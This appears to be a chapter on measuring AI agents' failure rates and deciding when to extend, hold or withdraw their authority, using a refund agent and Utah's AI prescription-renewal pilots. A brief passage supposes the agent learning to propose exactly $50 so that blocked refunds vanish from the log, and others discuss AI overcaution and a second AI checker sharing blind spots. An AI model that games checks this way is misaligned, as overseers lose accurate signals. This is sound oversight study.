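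*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* tested whether the triangle exists, using records from more than 25,000 workplaces. Less severe events in a mine can help predict a later death there, according to the trade magazine ISHN, which interviewed co-author Yorio. *Heinrich Revisited* also finds that lower-severity incidents in American mines can predict deaths in a later year, though with significant caveats. Neither result means that preventing a given minor accident makes a death less likely. A badly run mine may have more minor accidents and more deaths, and better gloves would reduce cut fingers without making a roof collapse less likely.

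A Campbell Institute white paper, which Wolters Kluwer summarises, argues that only some near misses contain the precursors of a serious injury or death. This is a more useful starting point than a fixed ratio because an organisation must ask what would have turned each near miss into serious harm. The prediction of serious harm is strongest when the failure of one known safeguard would have been enough to cause it.

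Suppose the payment software blocks 30 class 1 refunds a month because the agent approved them for more than the $50 limit. If a faulty update switched off the limit for a day, the shop could expect about one such refund to go out. The shop can use the blocked refunds to estimate how often this serious failure would happen because both begin with the same mistake. But the 56 badly worded messages in the pilot provide no basis for predicting how often the agent will pay a stranger.

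A fall in near misses can also mislead. If the agent learns that the software rejects refunds over $50, it may start proposing exactly $50 for the same claims. The blocked payments would disappear from the log, but the agent would still be misjudging the claims.

### Multiplying the steps that lead to harm

A serious failure usually needs several things to go wrong, and the shop may be able to measure each of them even if it never sees them happen together. For a payment to a stranger, the calculation is

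P(harm) = P(trigger) × P(error, given the trigger) × P(missed safeguard, given both)

Lookalike recipients trigger the failure. They occur in 1 request in 1,000, and the agent confuses them 1% of the time. If a clerk reviews each proposal and misses one wrong recipient in ten, the shop pays a stranger in one request in a million, or about once every seven years of operating in class 1.

The words "given both" matter because the clerk's miss rate of one in ten might come from seeded errors with obviously different names. With lookalikes, the name and the product both match, so the clerk may miss every one. The failure rate would then be 1 in 100,000, the same as without the clerk.

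The difference can be large even for two events. If each happens 1% of the time, the chance that they coincide depends on how closely they are related:

| Relationship between the two events | Chance that both happen |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.11% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.51% |
| Each happens only when the other does | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to detect in a pilot, makes the combined failure 11 times as likely as it would be if the two failures were independent. Anyone who multiplies two small probabilities should therefore look for causes that could produce both events, such as a misleading record that the agent and the clerk both read. A second AI system that checks the agent's work may miss the same problems the agent does, particularly if both use the same model.

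An agent's earlier work can also be a shared cause of failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tasks can't be assumed independent when memory or tools link one to the next. For example, if the refund agent saves a note that two lookalikes are the same person, it may repeat the mistake on every later request from either of them.

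Measuring each step under the conditions that the previous step creates is safer. The shop already has about 100 mistaken proposals from its 10,000 tests with lookalikes, and it can mix them into the clerks' ordinary work. If the clerks miss 10 of the 100, the upper bound on their miss rate for this error is about 16%. Multiplying that bound by the agent's upper bound of 1.2% and the 1 in 1,000 share of lookalikes gives about two payments to strangers per million requests. To support the same figure by counting clean cases, the shop would need about 1.5 million of them, or more than ten years of class 1.

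Each of those two upper bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the shop can be only about 90% confident in the combined figure. The figure also covers just one route to the harm. If the agent can pay a stranger for some other reason, the shop has to find that route and estimate its risk separately.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also multiply conditional probabilities, but their steps are increasing levels of severity. They give a model a set of prompts, keep those with the worst responses, generate variations of those prompts that produce responses at least as bad, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. The calculation doesn't assume the steps are independent, because each probability is measured only among cases that reached the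 previous level of severity.

Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often 12 language models would produce extremely long responses, sometimes with as few as 200 trials. However, they generated the prompts from random numbers, so these don't resemble what people type. They caution that the results allow a controlled comparison between models but don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

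### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods covers every way the agent could fail, so the shop has to combine them. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers. It argues that these developers should draw more on the methods other safety-critical industries use.

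*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. Here is what they might contain for the refund agent.

| Part | Refund agent's safety case |
|---|---|
| Objective | No more than one payment to a stranger in 100,000 class 1 requests |
| Arguments | The agent picks the wrong order only when customers look alike, and clerks catch most of those mistakes |
| Evidence | 10,000 tests with lookalikes, 10,000 clean ordinary requests, and the clerks' results on 100 mistaken proposals |
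| Scope | The tested model and instructions, refunds up to $50, the shop's present customers, and a clerk reviewing every payment |

Writing the case out makes its weakest point easier to find. The claim that only lookalikes cause the problem rests on 10,000 ordinary requests handled without error, far too few to show that the agent meets an objective of 1 error in 100,000. The shop would need either many more ordinary cases or a technical reason why the agent can't pick the wrong order in any other way. The case is also limited in scope and doesn't support letting the agent pay without a clerk.

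The main objection to safety cases is that a developer can build one to reach the conclusion it wants. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. For instance, a developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might test it on tasks less likely to bring out that ability. A developer can do this without being dishonest, since people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

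The refund agent's project team faces the same temptation. If it assumes that clerks catch lookalikes as often as other errors, it gets a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, well within the objective. If it assumes that clerks miss them all, the rate is 1 in 100,000, which leaves no room for error. A team that hasn't tested the clerks on lookalikes could defend either assumption. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts developers' freedom to choose the methods that best suit their system as an advantage, but that freedom also makes it easier to choose the convenient assumption.

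It seems more realistic to treat developers as advocates for their own product and give someone outside the project the time, access and authority to challenge their case. Asking developers to be neutral probably won't solve this. The two sides should also agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to reject the case. For the refund agent, one payment to a stranger whose details didn't resemble the customer's would be enough, because it would disprove the claim that the agent pays the wrong person only when their details are similar.

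## Deciding to extend, hold or withdraw authority

After the refund pilot and the tests with lookalikes, the shop has to decide whether the agent may pay class 1 refunds without a clerk. It can extend the agent's authority, hold it where it is while gathering more evidence, or withdraw some of it. The evidence alone doesn't determine the choice. Shajari points out that two owners can reach different decisions from the same evidence about a trading model. One may forbid it to place orders, while the other allows practice trades with small limits and a person's confirmation.

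The shop can work through the decision in six steps:

1. Check that the evidence concerns this risk class, this version of the agent and this setting.
2. Compare the upper bound for each kind of failure with its tolerated rate.
3. Estimate the loss if the true failure rate is as high as the upper bound.
4. Choose how many cases the agent will handle next.
5. Decide which results will trigger a demotion.
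6. Name who decides and who can veto.

### From a failure rate to a monthly loss

For the first step, it helps to separate what Shajari calls the validity and applicability of evidence. A test result is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if its assumptions still match the system and its surroundings. The refund pilot's results are valid, but they come from a period when a clerk reviewed every proposal. They therefore apply to the decisions the agent proposes, but much less to how customers and thieves will behave once no clerk is checking first. This favours moving to review after action first, and to a sampled audit later.

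The next two steps are mostly arithmetic. Suppose the shop tolerates paying the wrong person in 0.1% of cases and each kind of money error in 1%.

| Failure | Upper bound | Tolerated rate | Failures a month at the upper bound | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person | 0.10% | 0.1% | 12 | $24,000 |
| Refund not due | 0.77% | 1% | 92 | About $2,800 |
| Wrong amount | 0.93% | 1% | 112 | About $900 |

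The agent passes on all three, though only just on the first. It fails the first if the shop uses the bound of 0.13%, which allows for mistakes the clerks missed. In that case, the shop should hold until about 1,000 more clean cases under review bring the bound back to 0.1%. Class 1 produces that many in two and a half days.

Even an agent that passes the pilot could pay strangers up to 12 times a month, which may surprise a manager who agreed to "0.1%". Auditing 600 refunds a month instead of reviewing all 12,000 would save 570 hours of clerks' time, worth about $14,000 at $25 an hour. If errors occurred at their upper-bound rates, they would cost nearly twice that. The savings would cover the errors only if the agent paid a stranger no more than about five times a month, or once in 2,300 cases, and the shop would need about 6,800 cases without such a payment to show this. The shop's tolerated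 rate was therefore too lenient, and the shop could have discovered this before the pilot by multiplying the rate by the monthly volume.

A smaller step lets the shop stop after fewer refunds, although it doesn't make each refund safer. Suppose a complaint about a misdirected payment takes two weeks to arrive. At full volume, the agent would have handled another 5,600 requests by then and, at the upper bound, misdirected five or six more payments. With a tenth of the customers, it would have handled 560, and the shop would expect another misdirected payment in at most about half of such cases.

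### How large the next step can be

A clean record can also answer a more direct question, which is how likely the agent is to get through the next batch without a serious failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for clean running hours has a close equivalent for cases. It too starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the pilot. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean is

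(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean cases, the chance that every further case will also be clean is 91% over the next 100 and 9% over the next 10,000. The shop has 3,000 clean cases, so if it wants to be 95% sure that the next step will be clean, it can extend authority to only about 160 more, which is less than half a day of class 1 cases.

The uniform prior is hard to defend, however. With n = 0 and m = 1, the formula gives the agent an even chance of failing its first case, and no sensible organization would start a pilot with an agent it thought that unreliable. A more optimistic prior would allow bigger steps, but the choice of prior would then largely determine the answer. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, object that assessors often pick a prior because it is plausible or mathematically convenient.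 Even flawless reasoning from such a prior rests on a premise nobody can justify.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic forecast. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and claims nothing more.

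Bishop and colleagues mostly use a simpler belief, the probability P that the system can't fail in the relevant way at all. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would get through the n cases already seen. The chance that the next k × n cases are clean is then at least the smallest value, over all x from 0 to 1, of

(P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x)

The worst case is a system that had a good chance of surviving the pilot but is likely to fail soon afterwards. For P = 0.9 and k = 3, the minimum is about 95%, at x near 0.6. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand can therefore be 95% confident of a clean run three times as long as the record so far. Bishop and colleagues call the length of this run the *confidence horizon*. Here are the horizons their figures imply after the refund agent's 3,000 clean cases.

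| Confidence before the pilot that no payment to a stranger can happen | Further cases with a 95% chance of no such payment | Time at class 1's full volume |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 120 | A few hours |
| 50% | 600 | A day and a half |
| 82% | 3,000 | About a week |
| 90% | 9,000 | About three weeks |
| 92% | 15,000 | Five or six weeks |
| 95% | 300,000 | About two years |

In the last row, nearly all the confidence was there before the pilot, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example of a million hours without failure. Such prior beliefs have been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

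They don't expect anyone to be very confident that a complex system built on machine learning can never fail. They find such confidence more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle. Similarly, the shop might be 90% confident that a short rule in the payment software can never fail, if the rule just rejects a refund when the order doesn't belong to the customer's account. It probably could not be that confident in the agent's own reading of names.

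If the shop can claim only that the failure rate is very low, not zero, the method still works for short steps, but its forecasts can't be better than that claim. If the shop starts from "below 1 in 1,000", the method will forecast as if the agent fails once in 1,000 cases, even after a billion cases without a failure, unless the shop adds other evidence.

### Growing without outrunning the evidence

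A horizon of 9,000 cases lasts seven and a half months at the pilot's planned volume of 1,200 a month, but only three weeks if the agent serves every customer. The shop could instead have the agent serve half its customers first. After one clean month, the record would be 9,000 cases and the horizon 27,000, which is more than two months at full volume. The intermediate step gives the shop time to notice problems and react before the agent reaches the horizon.

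Bishop and colleagues work through a similar case with industrial vehicles, such as self-driving trucks in a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without an accident, and the owner has enough prior confidence for a horizon five times as long as that record. If the owner then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If the owner adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

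One objection is that each new step tests the earlier belief on customers or road users, who usually haven't agreed to it. The method quantifies the risk they bear but doesn't remove this problem. It also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and it makes no allowance for failure, so a single accident wipes out the confidence it has built up. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that the target can't be met. They concede that the method becomes inadequate later, when even an acceptably safe fleet has driven far enough to have accidents.

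The regulation of long flights by twin-engine airliners is an older precedent for extending authority as a record improves. US rules once kept most of these aircraft within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration began allowing longer diversions under rules known as ETOPS, and the permitted distance grew as engines became more reliable. For diversions of up to 120 minutes, the worldwide fleet of an aircraft type should have no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. The limit is 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that.

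These limits more than offset the longer exposure. If one engine stops and the other fails independently at the permitted rate, the chance of losing the second engine is 1 in 10,000 during a two-hour diversion and about 1 in 17,000 during a three-hour diversion under the stricter limit. Because these figures depend on the engines failing independently, the rules also restrict having the same mechanic work on both during one visit.

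ETOPS works partly because regulators track single-engine shutdowns, which happen often enough across a worldwide fleet to measure, while the loss of both engines is far too rare. Class 2 refunds can be ten times as large as class 1 refunds, so the shop would need roughly a tenth of the class 1 error rate to keep the same expected loss per refund.

### Triggers for demotion

Demotion should be easier than promotion. If the shop demotes a good agent by mistake, clerks have some extra work until someone corrects it, but a bad agent that keeps its authority goes on making payments. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, software demotes a skill automatically when either the correction rate or the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar requests rises above a set level. To regain its authority, the agent has to meet the full promotion rule again, including a new authorisation from a person. Weber and Taneja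 don't propose values for either trigger.

Setting the values takes some care. If independent reviewers audit 150 class 1 refunds a week and the agent's true rate of money errors is 1.5%, as the shop estimated, they would find two or three errors in an average week.

| Errors in a week that trigger a demotion | Weeks with a false alarm at a 1.5% error rate | Weeks with an alarm if the rate triples |
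|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% (about ten a year) | 90% |
| 6 | 3% (one or two a year) | 67% |

A trigger of six is probably better for refunds of up to $50, because it would usually catch a tripled error rate within two weeks, and managers who see ten false alarms a year soon learn to ignore them.

For serious failures, the trigger has to be consistent with the tolerated rate. The shop planned to stop the pilot after any leak of customer details, and it might want to keep that rule after promotion. But an agent that paid strangers at the tolerated 0.1% would set it off within days. The agent's true rate would have to be about 1 in 234,000 for it to have a 95% chance of getting through a month of class 1 without such a payment. A shop that would demote the agent after the first payment to a stranger doesn't tolerate 0.1%, and its 3,000 clean cases are far too few to show that the agent meets the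 rate it wants.

The shop shouldn't always wait for a failure before demoting the agent. It can also do so if clerks start missing more of the seeded errors, if the audit falls behind, or if a new kind of customer arrives whom the pilot didn't cover. As with Shajari's trading agent, demotion can be warranted even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

Shajari suggests recording an isolated minor anomaly but waiting for a pattern before acting, and intervening immediately on credible evidence of serious misbehaviour. The response can also be partial. After a run of wrong amounts, for example, the shop could lower the agent's limit to $20 and still let it answer questions about orders.

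Before restoring the old limit, the shop has to find out what went wrong. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes. The agent may have got worse, in which case they would roll it back and review it more often. The experts it learned from may have changed their methods, so it needs new examples. Or the standard may have changed, so someone has to rescore the old results before comparing them with the new ones. For instance, if the shop has recently told clerks to be stricter about worn shoes, the correction rate will rise even if the agent hasn't changed.

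### What evidence survives an update

A new model doesn't make the old pilot's results false, but they may no longer apply. Shajari describes three responses, which an owner can combine:

- The owner reduces the system's authority, for example to recommendations only, until new tests justify more.
- The system keeps only those parts of its authority whose evidence still applies.
- The system keeps all its authority if the earlier evidence explicitly covered this kind of change and the owner's policy still accepts it.

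The second option is usually the most sensible for the refund agent. When the model changes, evidence that the payment software blocks refunds over $50 still applies because that software hasn't changed, but evidence about how often the agent misreads a claim no longer does.

The shop can recover some of the lost evidence with little work by running past requests through both versions. If the versions disagree on 240 of 12,000 requests, reviewers can check those in 12 hours. Where the versions agree, the new one has made no new mistake, so any deterioration must be among the 240. If the new version is wrong in 60 of them and the old one in 90, the new version makes 30 fewer errors across the 12,000. A replay can't test conversations or kinds of request missing from the old records.

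Since 2022, US law has explicitly let the Food and Drug Administration approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application each time, but a significant change outside the plan needs its own review.

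The plan suits foreseeable changes, such as retraining an image-reading program on scans from another machine. It suits the refund agent less well, because a vendor's new language model may behave differently in ways nobody could list beforehand. Planned changes also have to stay within the device's intended use. The shop should copy that restriction, so that an update plan can let an agent keep its authority but not extend it.

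The same problem arises when the setting changes, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a driverless car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each half of the year, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous than the colder ones. The aim is to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

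After 200 clean scenarios in the warmer months, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of meeting that target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the colder months raises this to about 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. That number depends on the assessor's beliefs, and each additional old scenario replaces less new evidence than the one before. The owner therefore can't make up for a lack of new evidence by adding more old evidence.

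The 90% figure is the weak point. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by noting that difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in the warmer months and 14% in the colder ones, but they don't show how to calculate 90% from those shares. The method also requires that the change being made probably makes things no worse. The shop would struggle to claim this about moving from class 1 to class 2, because larger refunds attract more thieves.

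Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but related research may help. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), earlier studies show that a record from before a change can strengthen safety claims when there is little data from after it. Those results depend on assumptions about the change, such as that it was an improvement, which people who have just paid for an update will be inclined to believe.

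### Who decides, and under what pressure

The refund agent's project team should present the evidence but not make the decision. The manager whose budget covers the losses could reasonably decide, with vetoes for the person responsible for customers' data and for the head of the clerks, who knows whether enough staff remain to take over from the agent. The manager should be able to extend the agent's authority only if neither of them vetoes it, but any of the three should be able to reduce it alone. Outside authorities may also intervene, as California's regulators did when they suspended the driverless-car company Cruise in 2023.

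Shajari distinguishes restoring authority from enlarging it. The owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and software may lower and restore that authority within the ceiling as evidence changes. Only the owner, or someone the owner authorises, can raise the ceiling. If the shop's warehouse scanner breaks, for example, software can suspend class 1 payments and resume them after the repair, but it can't extend the agent's authority to class 2.

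Past investment is one of several pressures to extend an agent's authority too soon. The shop may have spent a year building the agent, and holding it back can feel like wasting that year. The time and money are gone whatever the shop decides, so the manager should ask whether the shop would adopt this agent today, on this evidence, if it were free.

Competition is harder to dismiss, because a rival that moves first may take customers. Bishop and colleagues observe that investment and political interest have created intense pressure to authorise autonomous vehicles. OpenAI still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a company can stop despite competition. Stopping is probably easier if the company has written down beforehand which results would require it.

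Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. If the shop raises the $50 limit by 10% at a time, each increase looks trivial, but after 25 of them the limit is above $500, and the agent is handling class 2 without a pilot. The shop can prevent this by comparing each proposed limit with the last one it tested rather than the current one. The list of medicines a clinic allows, or the streets where a company lets its cars drive, can expand in the same way.

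Withholding a better system also does harm. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found a larger share of cancers at screening with AI support than without it. Hospitals that waited years for the final results kept using the less sensitive method. The wait was defensible because nobody yet knew whether the AI-supported procedure would miss more of the cancers that appear between screenings, but some women were probably diagnosed later as a result.

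Comparing the upper bound on the agent's error rate with the clerks' observed rate would hide the errors caused by delay, because it assumes the worst about the agent but not about the clerks. For errors the shop can correct, it is fairer to compare the best estimate for each. If the clerks were wrong 3% of the time and the agent 1.5%, each month of delay would mean about 180 extra wrong decisions in class 1. For irreversible harm, the upper bound deserves more weight, but the clerks should be judged by their upper bound too.

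A hold should therefore come with a date and a list of the missing evidence, such as the refund agent's 1,000 extra reviewed cases. Otherwise the shop may leave a good agent waiting indefinitely, or promote a poor one because everybody is tired of waiting.

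## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah was the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs the service. A doctor approves every renewal at first, and if the results are good enough, later renewals go out without a doctor's approval. Doctronic argued that renewals were a good place to start because they take up doctors' time and patients who can't get them may stop taking their medicine. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

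### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The Office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals. The term was 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either the Office or the company could end the agreement at any time.

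The AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, but it may not start or change a treatment. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the prescription goes to a pharmacy.

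The AI has to escalate a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

The agreement listed 192 medicines and excluded controlled substances. Limiting the AI to renewals removes a good deal of risk, because a clinician has already judged that the medicine suits the patient. But the same rules apply to vitamin E and to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. The list also includes both nitroglycerin and sildenafil, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure if a patient takes them together. The AI can prevent that only if the patient mentions the other medicine or it appears in the prescription record.

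The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital is a sedative in some headache pills. If the state had classified each medicine by its worst credible outcome, it might have excluded flecainide from the start.

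Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. A patient who falls ill at home may tell a family doctor or a hospital and never contact Doctronic, so the reports may miss some cases.

### How the review shrinks

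The agreement first requires review before the AI acts, then review after it acts, and finally an audit of a sample. Utah later made a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce gives Legion's terms in a comparison of the two agreements.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
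| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Over 98% |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | Over 99% |
| Later audit | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Doctronic must now reach 250 filled prescriptions in a medicine group before that group can move to the second phase, according to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Office must also approve the move. The requirement was originally a single total, and the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients, whatever they take. An amendment changed it to a separate count for each group. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from January 2026, also describes a separate count, of 250 reviews in each medication class.

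This is an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills could have freed the AI to renew blood thinners. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes, so if those are the groups, the first phase now requires 2,250 prescriptions in all. But some classes still contain very different medicines. Aspirin and apixaban share one, and 250 uneventful aspirin renewals would provide little evidence about whether the AI can renew apixaban safely.

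Doctronic's agreement also sets no minimum passing level for any of its measures, which include the share of requests the AI approves and the share of the AI's decisions that physicians agree with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes a numeric agreement rate as an ordinary condition for reducing review, but its first clinical pilot began without that safeguard. Measuring the approval rate could even encourage carelessness, because the AI can raise it by escalating fewer patients.

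The agreement also does not require Doctronic to keep the same version of the AI throughout the test. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops" from clinical results into the AI's training, but it does not promise to repeat the early reviews after a change.

Before the pilot, a study of 500 urgent-care cases found that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. Founders of Doctronic, the company that makes the AI, co-wrote the study. More importantly, diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

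### Testing Legion's thresholds

Legion's terms are easier to assess because they contain numbers. Agreement of "over 98%" allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, since a fifth would bring agreement down to exactly 98%. With four disagreements, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3.6%. Agreement of "over 99%" allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, with an upper bound of about 1.6%. Legion's chance of passing depends on how often physicians would disagree with its AI in the long run.

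| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The second threshold is much stricter, but patients may already have taken the medicine by the time it catches a problem. An AI with a 2% disagreement rate has a 44% chance of reaching the second phase, where physicians would disagree with about 20 of every 1,000 decisions it made. Some of those would be unnecessary escalations, which are mostly harmless, but others could be renewals that the physician would have stopped. Requiring more cases before the AI enters the second phase would expose fewer patients to these errors, but it would take more of physicians' time.

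Serious failures need to be counted separately. Legion's AI must immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. If it missed none of these patients in the first 250 cases, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 84 cases, by the zero-failure formula. If it missed none in all 1,250 cases, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 25 serious failures, and an audit of 5% of them, the minimum under Doctronic's agreement, would find one or two.

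An AI could also meet both agreement thresholds without being safe. Physicians may defer to the AI's recommendation (automation bias), which would raise the agreement rate, and they rely largely on the information the AI collected. If the AI never asks about a new pregnancy, neither it nor the physician has a reason to object to the renewal. The agreement rate also doesn't measure what happens to patients afterwards.

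No figure shows how often two physicians would agree on a renewal. If they would disagree on 5% of renewals, even an excellent AI would struggle to reach 98% agreement with honest reviewers. Ordinary practice isn't a very high standard. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue, with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. It acknowledges that precise national data on these reviews are scarce. The state could have collected its own data by having physicians review a sample of ordinary renewals the same way they reviewed the AI's.

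### The results so far

In May 2026, Utah released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
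|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87, finding the AI too cautious |

Physicians would have held back renewals for 258 of these patients, but the AI recommended renewal for 65 of them. It therefore missed about a quarter of the cases that physicians thought needed another look, a much worse result than the 91% agreement rate suggests. In the second phase, those 65 prescriptions would have gone to pharmacies before a physician could ask for further checks, such as a blood test.

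Most of the 65 may have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses of disagreements rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

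The Office also called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is reasonable while physicians are available to take the escalated cases, but it would be less reasonable if patients gave up and went without their medicine. Neither agreement rate measures whether that happens.

On 22 October 2026, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published an investigation with later figures, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety concerns. The company claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

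Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is under 26%, far below the 72% in the May data. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 72% is a share of cases in which the AI either recommended renewal or escalated, while the 2,317 may include patients who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a medicine that wasn't on the list. The AI may also have escalated more patients as the pilot went on. Neither account of the figures confirms either explanation.

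The rise from 91% to 97% is also unexplained. The AI may have improved, or Doctronic may have used a narrower definition of disagreement. The state's 9% included every case in which a physician wanted more information, whereas in the 13 flagged cases two physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. Doctronic may have counted only those 13, which would be 3% of about 430 renewals, a total compatible with "fewer than 600". This is a guess, but a narrower definition could easily account for the whole difference.

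Neither figure would meet Legion's first threshold of over 98%. The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the company would have heard of every one, fewer than 600 cases without an adverse event can't rule out a rate of 1 in 200. And if physicians approved each renewal beforehand, the result reflects their review as well as the AI's performance.

The low volume makes the amended rule hard to satisfy. If only renewals finished by the AI count, at most two medicine groups could have reached 250 by the end of September. At fewer than 67 renewals a month, all nine groups would take almost three years to reach 250, even if the renewals were divided evenly among them. Ruling out a serious failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious failure, or 37 years at that pace.

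The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises to verify companies' key figures, and state law requires it to audit them during a pilot. But Nonalgorithmic reports that the state was only beginning to review Doctronic's figures in October, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. By then, the original 12-month term was nearly over.

### The medical board and other critics

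Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The board that advises the state on licensing doctors learned about the agreement only after the service was running. Its chair, Alan Smith, said at a March 2026 meeting that he feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths", as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports.

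On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and other medicines, and that without one, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board supported exploring AI but wanted people with medical training to review each proposal first.

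The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. It promised to require consistent safety before going further, and invited the board to examine the results and help assess later proposals.

The reply fairly defends the first phase, in which a physician can stop a bad renewal, but it does much less to justify the second. The board described the assessment patients ought to get, but many evidently don't get it from their own doctors. It would be useful to compare how often AI and ordinary renewals continue a medicine that should have been stopped, but the state has no published figure for ordinary renewals.

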